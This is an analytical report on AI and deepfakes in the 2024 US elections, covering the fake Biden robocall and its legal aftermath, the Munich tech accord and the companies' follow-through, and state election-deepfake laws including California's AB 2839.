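# Tech Policy Press on generative AI and deepfakes in the 2024 elections

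## Tech Policy Press and the fake Biden robocall of January 2024

Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy. Justin Hendrix, its chief executive and editor, founded it with Bryan Jones, who now chairs the board. According to Tech Policy Press' *About Us* page, the founders and small donors provided most of its early funding; its backers in 2024 included Reset.tech and the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations. The page lists election integrity among the publication's main concerns. Its coverage of that subject during and after the 2024 election year included the use of AI to deceive voters.

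The coverage consisted of staff reporting, contributed articles and podcasts. Outside contributors write without pay, and Tech Policy Press' *Contributor Guidelines* state that their views are not necessarily those of the publication. Hendrix hosts podcast interviews, including *Three Perspectives on Generative AI and Elections* with Samuel Woolley, Lindsay Gorman and Scott Babwah Brennen, who had each recently published research on the subject.

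A few terms recur in this coverage. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. A deepfake is realistic audio, video or imagery, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A cheapfake is deceptive media made without AI, for example by cropping, slowing or miscaptioning real footage. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, because people know that fakes exist. A provenance signal is a watermark or signed metadata that records where a piece of media came from and whether AI made it.

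Forecasts of AI's role in the 2024 elections varied. The Journalist's Resource reported that in December 2023 Katie Harbath, a former head of elections policy at Facebook, predicted that AI would play a part, but not "at the scale yet that everyone imagines". Bill Gates wrote the same month that significant use of AI by the general population of rich countries was still 18 to 24 months away, which would have put it after the US vote. Senator Amy Klobuchar was more alarmed, warning in January 2024 that fake robocalls had "the potential to destroy democracy". Lau and Tolentino (2024) quoted her in *January 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, one of the monthly digests the two consultants contributed to Tech Policy Press.

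Hendrix co-wrote a New York University report, published in February 2024, on digital threats to the elections. Although deepfakes dominated the discussion, the report identified the spread of disinformation on social media as "the biggest digital threat", according to the summary by Lau and Tolentino (2024) in *February 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the report is right, rules aimed only at AI fakes leave most of the problem in place, since a platform can spread a miscaptioned photograph as widely as a cloned voice. The fake Biden robocall, the year's first notorious American case, does not fit this account well, because it was an AI fake spread by telephone.

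### How the call was made and traced

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, discouraging them from voting. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, called it the first known use of AI voice cloning at significant scale to deter voters in an American election. The most detailed account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, fined the man responsible.

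He was Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. One of his clients at the time was Dean Phillips, the congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, who had hired Kramer to get him onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. Kramer said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the robocall. The campaign also denied any involvement, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) noted.

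Kramer began on the Friday by asking the company Voice Broadcasting for a Sunday-night robocall to perhaps 25,000 numbers. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script he had written to an acquaintance, a street magician familiar with AI tools. The script accused Republicans of pushing Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary, and dismissed this as "a bunch of malarkey", a phrase Kramer chose because people associate it with Biden. It then urged listeners to "save" their vote for the general election: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." This was false, since people who vote in the primary can still vote in November.

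The magician used ElevenLabs voice-cloning software, which can read a typed script in a particular person's voice. By 10:13 the same morning he had sent Kramer two versions. He charged $150, which Kramer's father paid. The audio itself reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to produce, according to the Brennan Center.

Kramer wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire number, because residents would be more likely to pick up, and one that belonged to someone in the campaign to write in Biden's name. Biden was not on the ballot because New Hampshire had kept its traditional early primary after the Democratic National Committee moved it later in the calendar. Kramer found a number in federal campaign-finance filings. The FCC withheld the owner's name, but PolitiFact identified her as Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party and treasurer of a committee promoting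 the write-in vote. Voice Broadcasting displayed her mobile number on the calls and, with Kramer's permission, added a closing line telling recipients to call it if they wanted no more calls.

The company placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m. Kramer later told investigators he had sent the message to 5,000 registered Democrats, about half the number in the company's records. At about 6:17 p.m., a stranger called Sullivan to ask about a political call from her number. Ten more calls came in by 8 p.m., while she was out at dinner. One woman said she had heard from President Biden and asked to be taken off the list. Sullivan complained to the state attorney general the next morning.

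Kramer wrongly assured the magician that nobody could trace the call because it was "spoofed", meaning that it carried a false caller ID. Spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen, but the companies that carry a call still know who passed it to them. The Industry Traceback Group, a telecoms consortium that traces calls for the FCC, found that Lingo Telecom was the first carrier for some of the calls. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer. Life named Voice Broadcasting, with which it shares owners, and its subpoena response of 7 February identified Kramer as the client. The public learned of Kramer's role on 23 February, when the magician told NBC News about it and said he had been asked to delete their emails. Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

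Lau and Tolentino covered the call in Tech Policy Press on 1 February, before its creator was publicly known. They briefly reported the alleged use of ElevenLabs and wrote that the episode "highlighted the potential for AI-generated media to undermine the 2024 election". They made no claim about votes lost in New Hampshire.

### The laws that applied

The FCC acted first on the technology, ruling unanimously on 8 February 2024 that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's limits on calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices generated by AI. The act, the main federal robocall law, prohibits such calls to homes without the recipient's prior consent, subject to some exemptions. Lau and Tolentino wrote that the ruling made AI voices in robocalls illegal, which is slightly too broad because callers with consent may still use them. They also noted that it gave state attorneys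 general a new tool against AI robocallers. Recipients can sue as well, for up to $1,500 a call, according to PBS's *FCC bans AI-generated voices in robocalls that can deceive voters*.

Kramer has taken credit for the change, saying on a podcast that February that without his robocall "these regulations would have never changed". But the FCC had already asked for public comment on AI and robocalls in November 2023, two months before the primary, though the scandal may well have sped up the decision.

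The FCC punished Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, and Covington's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the agency did not accuse him or Lingo of breaking the robocall law. The Act makes it illegal to knowingly transmit misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, whatever the call says. The offence was putting Sullivan's number on the calls, and the cloned voice was evidence of what Kramer meant to achieve. He would presumably have faced the same penalty if a human impressionist had read the same script from behind the same number.

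Fraud at common law requires a false statement of a material fact, knowledge that it is false, an intent to deceive, and a victim who acts on it. The FCC explained that intent to defraud under the caller ID law doesn't require such a victim, so the agency did not need to find a voter who stayed at home. It also found that Kramer intended to harm Sullivan, since he had expected people to call her back.

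The FCC based the $6 million fine on a sample of 3,000 calls, after staff confirmed that every one had displayed Sullivan's number. It started from $1,000 a call, its usual figure for mass spoofing, and doubled it because it considered the conduct intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. The same rate for all 9,581 calls would have come to about $19 million. The agency proposed the fine in May 2024 and imposed it in September, with one commissioner dissenting. Kramer acknowledged receiving the proposal but never answered it.

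The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against the carrier Lingo for breaking its rules on caller ID authentication. US phone companies must authenticate caller ID under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the carrier that puts a call onto the network vouches for the number by attaching a digital signature. In August 2024, Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check more thoroughly who its customers are.

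New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under its own election laws. In May, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 26 charges: 13 felony counts of voter suppression, for trying to keep people from the polls, and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, for using Biden's voice. The charges covered thirteen residents who had received the call, with one count of each kind per resident. Five of the residents were in Rockingham County, three each in Belknap and Grafton, and two in Merrimack.

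### Acquittal, civil judgment and an unpaid fine

The criminal case went to a jury in Belknap County in June 2025, with 11 counts of each offence combined into a single trial, and the jury acquitted Kramer. He did not deny organising the calls. He testified that he had wanted to give the country a wake-up call about AI, and that this would be his "one good deed this year". According to Ramer's Associated Press report, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer's lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not cover the primary because it was a straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. They also argued that Kramer could not have impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary.

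On 13 June the jury acquitted Kramer of all charges. Ramer wrote that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but juries do not give reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether they accepted the straw-poll argument, believed the story about the wake-up call, or thought the state had not proved its case. The FCC's evidence casts some doubt on the claim that Kramer wanted to raise an alarm. On the morning after the calls, he sent the magician a link to a news article with the message "shhhhhhh". He then said nothing in public for five weeks, until after the magician had exposed him.

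A civil suit had the opposite outcome. The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer and the three companies in March 2024. They sued under the robocall law and two New Hampshire statutes on political messages, which require prerecorded messages to identify their sponsor and forbid misrepresenting where a call comes from. They also relied on section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or attempting to. This last claim was the most ambitious, since the recording contained no open threat. The plaintiffs argued that it implied one, that people who voted on Tuesday would put their November vote at risk. The court had earlier refused to dismiss this claim, holding that the complaint plausibly described an attempt to intimidate or coerce.

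Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation settled in 2025, acknowledging in a consent judgment that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters", the League of Women Voters reported. Kramer never appeared in court, and on 21 November 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him on all four claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) sets out the damages. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the robocall law and $2,000 under the state statutes, and the court could triple the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. That made $7,500 each, or $22,500 in all. The judgment also includes an injunction barring Kramer from running similar robocalls anywhere in the country.

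His acquittal did not block the civil claims. They rested on different statutes, and a civil plaintiff only has to show that something is more likely than not, rather than prove it beyond reasonable doubt as a prosecutor must.

The League's legal director, Caren Short, called the ruling a "critical precedent against the weaponization of artificial intelligence in elections". That seems generous. Kramer defaulted, so he was taken to have admitted the facts in the complaint, and nobody contested the evidence against him. The report also assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under section 11(b), a question on which other courts have disagreed. The earlier refusal to dismiss is probably more useful to future plaintiffs, because the defendants contested the case at that stage.

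Kramer says he will not pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he told a reporter (Insurance Journal, 2025). But the court had entered his default in August 2024, nearly ten months before the acquittal. As of December 2025, he was also still refusing to pay the $6 million FCC fine, which the agency can refer to the US Department of Justice for collection. The FCC did not respond to the reporter's request for comment. It had been working on further AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency, but has since shown signs of loosening regulation. Meanwhile, a number of states have passed their own deepfake laws.

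### Did the call keep anyone from voting?

Kramer has maintained that the call did no real damage. On the same podcast, he compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws and described the robocall as "an innocuous happening", though he conceded that some people might feel disenfranchised. He may be right if he means that turnout did not suffer, but there is no measurement to support or refute that.

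Little is known about the call's effect on voters. All three of the voters who sued realised that the voice was not Biden's, and all three voted. They are not a representative sample, since people who spot a fake and are angry about it are the most likely to sue. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, so the call did not lose him the contest, but it may have lost him some votes. The figure of 9,581 is the number of calls placed. There is no record of how many people listened to the end, or how many of those believed what they heard.

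Nobody in the proceedings had much reason to estimate how many votes were lost, because each case could be decided without that number. The FCC needed to show only Kramer's intent, the Voting Rights Act covers attempts, and statute fixed the voters' damages.

The call's effect on turnout would have been hard to measure. Earlier primaries are a poor baseline because in this one the sitting president was not on the ballot and the national party had rejected the date. Comparing the people Kramer called with other residents would not work either, because those on his list had voted in the 2020 Democratic primary and were more likely than most to vote again. The best available test would be to use the state's record of who voted to compare people on the list who were called with any who were not. Even then, Tuesday's turnout would reflect the correction as well as the call. By Monday the call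 was national news, the White House had confirmed that it was fake, and Sullivan was spending the day correcting it for as many people as she could reach.

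## The Munich accord of February 2024 and what the companies did

On 16 February 2024, less than four weeks after the New Hampshire robocall, twenty technology companies announced a joint pledge at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials. The Munich Security Conference (2024) published the text as *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. The pledge, or the Munich accord, is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

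Truepic (2024), one of the twenty signatories, published the launch announcement, which lists them all. They included the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI, and the social media companies Meta, TikTok, Snap and X. ElevenLabs, whose software had cloned Biden's voice, signed too. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, noted that Midjourney, the maker of a popular image generator, had not signed. They called X's participation one of the day's biggest surprises, because Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams.

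Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr joined later, and the Munich Security Conference now lists 27 signatories. LinkedIn and GitHub count separately, although Microsoft owns both.

### What the companies promised

The accord applies to "Deceptive AI Election Content", meaning convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election. The term also covers convincing AI-generated media that give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

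That definition does not cover text. If a chatbot writes that the polls close at nine when they close at seven, its maker has no duty under the accord, though the accord would cover the same sentence spoken in a synthetic voice. In January 2024, the nonprofit AI Democracy Projects had already found that five AI models regularly gave inaccurate answers to questions about voting, according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024).

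The accord also leaves out research models and those primarily for business-to-business use, on the grounds that they "present different risks". That is plausible for a research demo few people can use, but less convincing for business tools, since a consultant with a company account can make the same fake as a member of the public with an app.

The signatories set themselves seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. They then made eight commitments.

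Two of the accord's commitments concern the making of AI media. Companies would develop technology such as watermarks, signed metadata and classifiers (software that estimates whether AI made a file), and assess their own models for the risk of election deception. The most widely adopted standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A social media platform can use this metadata to label a file only if the image generator attached it and the file still carries it. The Brennan Center (2024) objected that C2PA marks are "trivially easy to remove".

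The companies would be "seeking to detect" deceptive content on their platforms if it was meant for public distribution and people could mistake it for real. This wording seems to leave out private messages. The companies would also be "seeking to appropriately address" what they found, for example by publishing policies or adding context, while protecting satire and political expression. They would share best practices and explore ways to share tools. The text never mentions removal, although the Brennan Center took the pledges to include removing deceptive content when needed. O'Brien and Swenson were closer to the wording when they wrote that the companies weren't committing to ban or remove deepfakes.

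Under the remaining commitments, the companies would tell the public how they handle deceptive content, keep talking to civil society groups and academics, and support public education.

A company that is "seeking to detect" fakes promises only to try, so a platform could miss most of them and still comply. The prevention goal is "researching, investing in, and/or deploying reasonable precautions", and because of the "and/or", a company could meet it with research alone. Each company also decides for itself what is reasonable.

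Some of this caution was honest, as when the signatories admitted that no combination of techniques could fully remove the risk. A promise to catch every fake would have been worthless. But they did not promise even things within their control, such as a number of staff or a date for labelling. The evaluation goal was to learn together from the outcomes, yet nobody promised to count how many fakes got through. All eight commitments ran only "through 2024".

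### The argument over a voluntary pact

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that no single company, government or civil society group could deal with the technology alone. He told O'Brien and Swenson that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not meant as a "straitjacket". They suggested that the vague wording had probably helped persuade such a varied group to sign. X, a large platform on which fakes could spread, might well have refused to sign a stricter text.

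European officials treated the pact as a supplement to the law. Věra Jourová of the European Commission welcomed the voluntary steps at the launch but promised to "insist on full compliance with all the laws", as the Munich Security Conference (2024) recorded. The United States had much less law for the pact to supplement, since Congress had passed no legislation on AI in politics. Some members of Congress praised the pledge but also wanted a law requiring labels, according to Nextgov's *Tech companies vow to fight deepfake election content* (2024).

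Critics doubted that the companies would keep their word. Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) noted that between November 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter and YouTube had dropped 17 policies that the campaign group considered critical. The three companies had also laid off more than 40,000 people in total, with significant cuts to content moderation staff. Free Press wanted human reviewers as well as automated tools. Bret Schafer of the Alliance for Securing Democracy called the accord "generally a positive step", but warned that companies could ignore it or withdraw, as X had done with the EU's code on disinformation.

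Bond (2024), in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, reported that the accord largely described work already under way. The Brennan Center said that half of the companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, and that nobody could tell how far they had kept them. It asked for monthly reports on staffing, spending, removals and the results of risk assessments. It also criticised Stability AI and Meta for releasing models that anyone can download, because a developer can't see how people use copies on their own computers.

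Common Dreams reported that some campaigners wanted companies to hold back text-to-video tools until better safeguards existed. The accord did not commit companies to this, but OpenAI and Google limited access to their new video generators that spring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May that he did not expect to release Sora, the company's video generator, "before an election this year".

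In their February digest for Tech Policy Press, Lau and Tolentino presented the accord as a response to growing pressure from regulators, AI researchers and advocacy groups, and noted that it did not ban political deepfakes. They did not argue for or against it. If they were right about the pressure, the accord was likely to work only as long as someone kept questioning the companies.

### Warner's letters and the companies' answers

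Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was the most persistent in asking what the companies had done. He had spoken in favour of the accord in Munich, but by May he was telling reporters it was time for the companies to "show us the beef". That month he wrote to the signatories asking for specifics. Dave Leichtman of Microsoft told CyberScoop that the proof would come after the election, and that he hoped the Brennan Center would agree the companies had done a good job.

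MeriTalk (2024) reported that Warner published 19 companies' answers on 7 August. The title of Barnabi (2024), *Warner disappointed with tech companies over AI misuse in election*, shows that he was not satisfied with them.

In September, signatories could also post statements on the accord's website. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) describes some real product changes. OpenAI had begun adding C2PA metadata to every DALL·E 3 image, and TikTok and LinkedIn had started reading such metadata and labelling the files. The update also reports that Anthropic had tested its models for election misuse before votes in India, South Africa, Mexico and elsewhere, and that Microsoft had held more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries for over 4,700 people in politics.

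Other entries are harder to count as progress. LG AI Research listed ChatEXAONE, an assistant for LG Group employees that cites its sources. The accord excludes it both because it is a business tool and because it produces text. LG also listed an ethics course due by 2026, after the commitments lapsed. Meta reported that it was moving its "AI info" label into a menu for posts that AI had only edited, which makes the label easier to miss.

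### The Brennan Center's assessment

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) assessed how the companies had followed through. It used three reporting opportunities: Warner's letter, the September website update and the Center's own request in December 2024. For each one, the researchers compared a company's statements with the eight commitments and rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported. They excused companies from commitments that did not fit their business. Arm, for instance, designs processors and did not need a policy on deepfakes. A composite score used each company's best rating from the three opportunities.

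Companies responded most often to Senator Warner, with about 85 percent giving him at least some information. That is apparently 22 of 26, since his office never contacted Zefr and Microsoft's answer also covered LinkedIn and GitHub. Only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. The study reports that fewer than half posted website updates, although the site carries statements from 14 signatories, slightly more than half. On average, companies addressed 66.4 percent of the eight commitments, so they typically left out two or three.

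The Brennan Center (2025) also published each company's ratings. Google and OpenAI met all eight commitments in the composite score, while NetApp reported nothing. X met one, partly met four and got the lowest rating on three.

The companies' answers to Warner varied widely in detail. On public education, Google listed election information panels on several services, €25 million for media literacy programmes and support for a fact-checking fund. On detection, X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but it described no technology to Warner for finding AI fakes, so outsiders cannot assess its detection work.

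The ratings measure how well a company reported, not exactly how well it behaved. In its September statement on public education, Google said little more than that it supported media literacy efforts, and the researchers rated the commitment only partly met. Google had written less about its programmes but had presumably not abandoned them over the summer.

A low rating is similarly ambiguous. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report on that occasion. The rest came from gaps in submitted reports. Microsoft got the lowest rating for assessing its models because it never mentioned such assessments, though it may have done them.

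High ratings need the same care, because the researchers accepted every claim as truthful without verifying it. They acknowledged this and recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

The study therefore gives good evidence about transparency, one of the eight commitments, and many companies did badly on it. It cannot show whether voters saw fewer fakes. TikTok told the Center that in the third quarter of 2024 it had found over 97 percent of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules before anyone reported them. That figure leaves out the videos TikTok missed, and the rules cover more than AI.

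To find out whether deception fell, outside researchers would need to estimate how many fakes circulated before and after the companies acted. But their access to platform data was getting worse. Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on its platforms, and X had made its data prohibitively expensive, as Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) pointed out.

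### After the commitments expired

The Just Security article appeared as the accord's term was ending, just before the next Munich conference, which took place a week before a German federal election. It urged companies to make their election work permanent, with steady staffing, published enforcement figures, product testing and data for researchers. At the conference, the organisers brought together 25 people from technology companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the accord's future.

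Warner tried again in March 2026, before the US midterms, when he sent 17 companies a list of measures against manipulated media, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The recipients included Midjourney, Reddit and Bluesky, none of which had signed the accord in 2024. He asked the companies to work more closely with candidates and election officials on authentication, give victims better ways to report fakes, and create public databases of media that broke the rules, as Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* reported. Like the accord, the requests were not binding.

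Chatbots had meanwhile become a much larger source of election information. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, a Tech Policy Press podcast with the Brennan Center's Lawrence Norden, Hendrix (2026) observed that millions of people now use chatbots to find and create such information. Chatbots mostly produce text, which the companies had left out of the accord.

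## State laws on election deepfakes, 2019 to 2026

State laws on election deepfakes are binding, unlike the Munich accord. They require labels on deceptive manipulated media about candidates or elections, or restrict such media. California and Texas passed the first ones in 2019, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Most of the others date from 2023 or later, and the New Hampshire robocall prompted many of them. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* reported that 29 states had such laws in effect in August 2026, and that courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's.

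Tech Policy Press published two contributed articles that compare these laws. Larkin (2025), in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, set out the definitions, restrictions and penalties in 18 states. Goldberg (2025), in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*, examined ten laws to find out which risks legislators had in mind.

States acted largely on their own. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign-finance law, took public comments in 2023 on a proposal to regulate AI in campaign advertisements. In September 2024 it declined to write a new rule, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for another candidate or party applies whatever the technology. In Congress, a Senate committee approved Amy Klobuchar's bill against deceptive AI media about federal candidates in May 2024, but the full Senate never passed it. As of June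 2026, federal law did not regulate AI in campaign advertisements, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

### Why the counts differ

Larkin's total of 18 states was slightly low even in January 2025. Goldberg counted 20, as did *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. The difference seems to be Florida and Mississippi, which Larkin left out. Both had laws from 2024, according to the table in WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*.

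The number of states with election deepfake laws also depends on the date of the count. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* put it at 21 in January 2025 and 28 that July. Massachusetts had a law for only about ten weeks, from November 2024 until its built-in repeal on 1 February 2025.

Some lists also cover a wider range of laws. Wiley's count of more than 30 states includes laws that let people sue over AI imitations of their face or voice, whether or not an election is involved. California is hard to summarize in a single entry. Courts have blocked two of its laws on election deepfakes, but WashU Law lists another, AB 2355, and mentions no court order against it. That law requires political committees to label AI-made advertisements.

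### What the laws contain

According to Goldberg, legislators mainly feared foreign and domestic threats to elections, false quotations that could damage their own reputations and lose them their seats, and poor public information, which got the most attention. They argued that voters have a right to know when speech is false or manipulated, and a separate right to true information. Goldberg objects that the labels do little for the second right, since they show only that someone has manipulated the media. Viewers could see a label on an accurate advertisement made with AI and none on an unedited speech full of lies.

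Most of the 18 laws in Larkin's comparison cover audio, images and video. Texas covers only video, while Idaho and Wisconsin leave out still images. Coverage can also depend on how the fake was made. New Hampshire's law, reproduced in AGORA's *New Hampshire HB 1596 (AI Usage in Political Advertising)* (2024), applies only to messages created using AI. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* requires that the fake depend substantially on "technical means" rather than on a human impersonator. A recording spliced together by hand could therefore break the law in Minnesota but not in New Hampshire.

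Thirteen of the laws apply only to media that would convince a "reasonable person", an imaginary viewer of ordinary good sense whom courts use as a standard. The test excludes obvious fakes, and a plaintiff doesn't have to find a voter who was actually fooled. Larkin writes that four states omit the test but names five (New Hampshire, Utah, Wisconsin, Texas and New York). Five must be right, since the comparison covers 18 states and 13 use the test.

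Larkin counts sixteen states that require a label on deepfakes. In New Hampshire, the label must state that AI manipulated or generated the media and that the speech or conduct shown did not occur. On a video, the label must stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. In an audio message, a voice must read it clearly at the beginning and the end and, if the recording is longer than two minutes, at least every two minutes in between. Minnesota and Texas make no exception for labelled deepfakes. R Street groups California with them as prohibiting deepfakes, but Larkin lists it among the states that require a label.

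Many of the laws apply only near an election. Larkin lists seven states with time limits, but the article also describes limits in New Mexico and Texas, for a total of nine. New Mexico's law applies for 30 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, and Colorado's for 60 and 90 days. Hawaii's applied from February of each election year until the general election, about nine months.

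Fourteen of the 18 states allow an injunction, a court order that in these cases usually requires the fake to be taken down. In Indiana only the affected candidate can bring a complaint. In New Mexico complaints can come from the attorney general, local prosecutors, the candidate, the person depicted or organisations representing voters. The burden of proof also varies. Florida prosecutors seeking a criminal penalty must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the advertisement lacked the required label and that its makers intended to injure a candidate or deceive. A civil plaintiff in Utah needs clear and convincing evidence of "intent to influence voting", which almost any campaign advertisement would provide.

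Penalties range from small fines to prison. Colorado's fines start at $100 or a tenth of the money spent on promoting the message, depending on the circumstances, while courts in Oregon can impose fines of up to $10,000. In Alabama a first offence is a misdemeanour, and another within five years is a felony. In Minnesota a first offence normally carries at most 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, which makes it a misdemeanour. Only a repeat offence within five years can bring up to five years in prison, so Larkin is wrong to describe Minnesota as the only state whose criminal charges are all felonies. A state or local candidate convicted under the Minnesota law also forfeits the nomination or office, which may be the more serious consequence for a politician.

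### An unlabelled call two days before a vote

Suppose a consultant sends voters a recorded message in a convincing AI clone of a candidate's voice two days before a state election. The candidate did not consent, the message has no label, and the consultant hopes to change the result.

In Texas, the deepfake offence would not apply. The call falls within the 30-day window, but the state's *Election Code* defines the offence as making and distributing a "deep fake video". A bill in the Texas Legislature would have extended it to audio, images and text, but the code still refers only to video. The consultant might still have broken the law, because the same section makes it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign communication in order to influence an election, and a call falsely presented as coming from the candidate arguably does that. The maximum charge for either offence is a Class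 A misdemeanour.

Minnesota's law would cover the call because its definition of a deepfake includes sound recordings. Larkin gives the window as 90 days before an election, which was the rule legislators passed in 2023. Since they amended it in 2024, the law has applied for 90 days before a party's nominating convention and after absentee voting begins for a primary or general election. The call would fall within the current window because absentee voting is well under way two days before the vote.

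The call would also be illegal in New Hampshire, where the window is 90 days and only a spoken label would have made it lawful. The candidate could seek an injunction and claim damages from the sponsor, but the law gives no such right to the voters who received the call. An injunction would probably come too late, because a robocall can reach thousands of people in one evening.

New Hampshire's law took effect on 1 August 2024, more than six months after the fake Biden call. Even if the law had been in force, a court might have had to decide whether it protected Biden, because it covers deepfakes of a candidate, election official or party "on the state or local ballot", and his name was not on the ballot.

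Larkin found "no apparent prosecutions" for using manipulated media in the 2024 elections and called the laws "largely symbolic". That judgement may be too harsh. Prosecutions are a poor measure of laws that rely mostly on injunctions, and Oregon and Utah do not appear to have criminal penalties. Some of the laws were also new; Alabama's took effect on 1 October 2024, five weeks before the general election. The laws may have deterred some campaigns from making fakes, but the lack of prosecutions is not evidence that they did.

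### California's AB 2839

The First Amendment strongly protects political speech. A state that restricts speech because of its content must usually show that it has a compelling reason and that the law is "narrowly tailored", meaning it restricts no more speech than necessary. Legislators were aware of this problem, and Louisiana's governor vetoed two deepfake bills because of it, as Goldberg noted.

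California's AB 2839 became the main test. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 17 September 2024, and it took effect immediately. It prohibited people from knowingly distributing, with malice, election communications that contained certain materially deceptive content. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, sued the same day. That July he had posted a video, labelled as parody, with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, Elon Musk reposted the video on X without saying it was a parody, and Newsom called Musk's post misleading (*Kohls v. Ellison*, 2024).

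On 2 October, Judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction against nearly all of the law, leaving in place one part on audio. He accepted that deepfakes pose significant risks, but wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". Kohls argued that the law restricted speech based on its content and forced speakers to add a disclaimer. California replied that the law served to prevent voter confusion, set a high standard of proof and applied only for a limited time.

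Goldberg found the argument about time the weakest part of the state's defence. The law applied from 120 days before an election until, in some cases, 60 days after it. The window for the general election of 5 November 2024 ran from 8 July to 4 January. Windows for a special election in April 2025 and its February primary extended the law's coverage to 28 June, for a total of almost a year. Officials did not call that special election until 10 December, two months after the window for its primary had opened, so nobody posting a video in November could have known about it.

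This calculation slightly overstates the problem, because the 60 days after an election applied only to content about election officials. Even without those days, the three windows form a continuous period of nearly ten months, from 8 July to 29 April.

Goldberg proposed limiting the ban to the 60 days before an election, which would leave time for a lawsuit and rely on the press to correct earlier fakes. That shorter period probably would not have saved AB 2839. When Mendez made the injunction permanent on 29 August 2025, he wrote that California "cannot pre-emptively sterilize political content". His objection applies equally to a shorter ban, particularly one covering the weeks when campaigns speak most. California appealed in September.

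Goldberg also wanted more officials to have the right to sue, especially city and county prosecutors. The United States has roughly half a million elected posts, many in places with little local news to expose a fake, and small campaigns may not be able to afford a lawyer. Minnesota already lets county and city attorneys seek injunctions. The proposal would help campaigns with legal costs but do less to speed up cases. As Goldberg acknowledges, campaigns need an injunction before the two sides have exchanged evidence, so a plaintiff must either go to court with a weak case or wait while the fake spreads. Giving local prosecutors this power is also risky because many of them are elected politicians. R Street objects more generally that such laws require officials and courts to rule on what is true in a campaign.

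The California law, AB 2839, also banned deepfakes of election officials. Goldberg suggests that this could weaken the liar's dividend, because anyone who dismissed a real video as a deepfake would be admitting to a crime. This is less convincing than Goldberg's other arguments for the law, because people who dismiss real videos this way normally blame someone else for the supposed fake. Goldberg also thought that the ban probably violated free speech, and recommended that election offices use official .gov web addresses instead.

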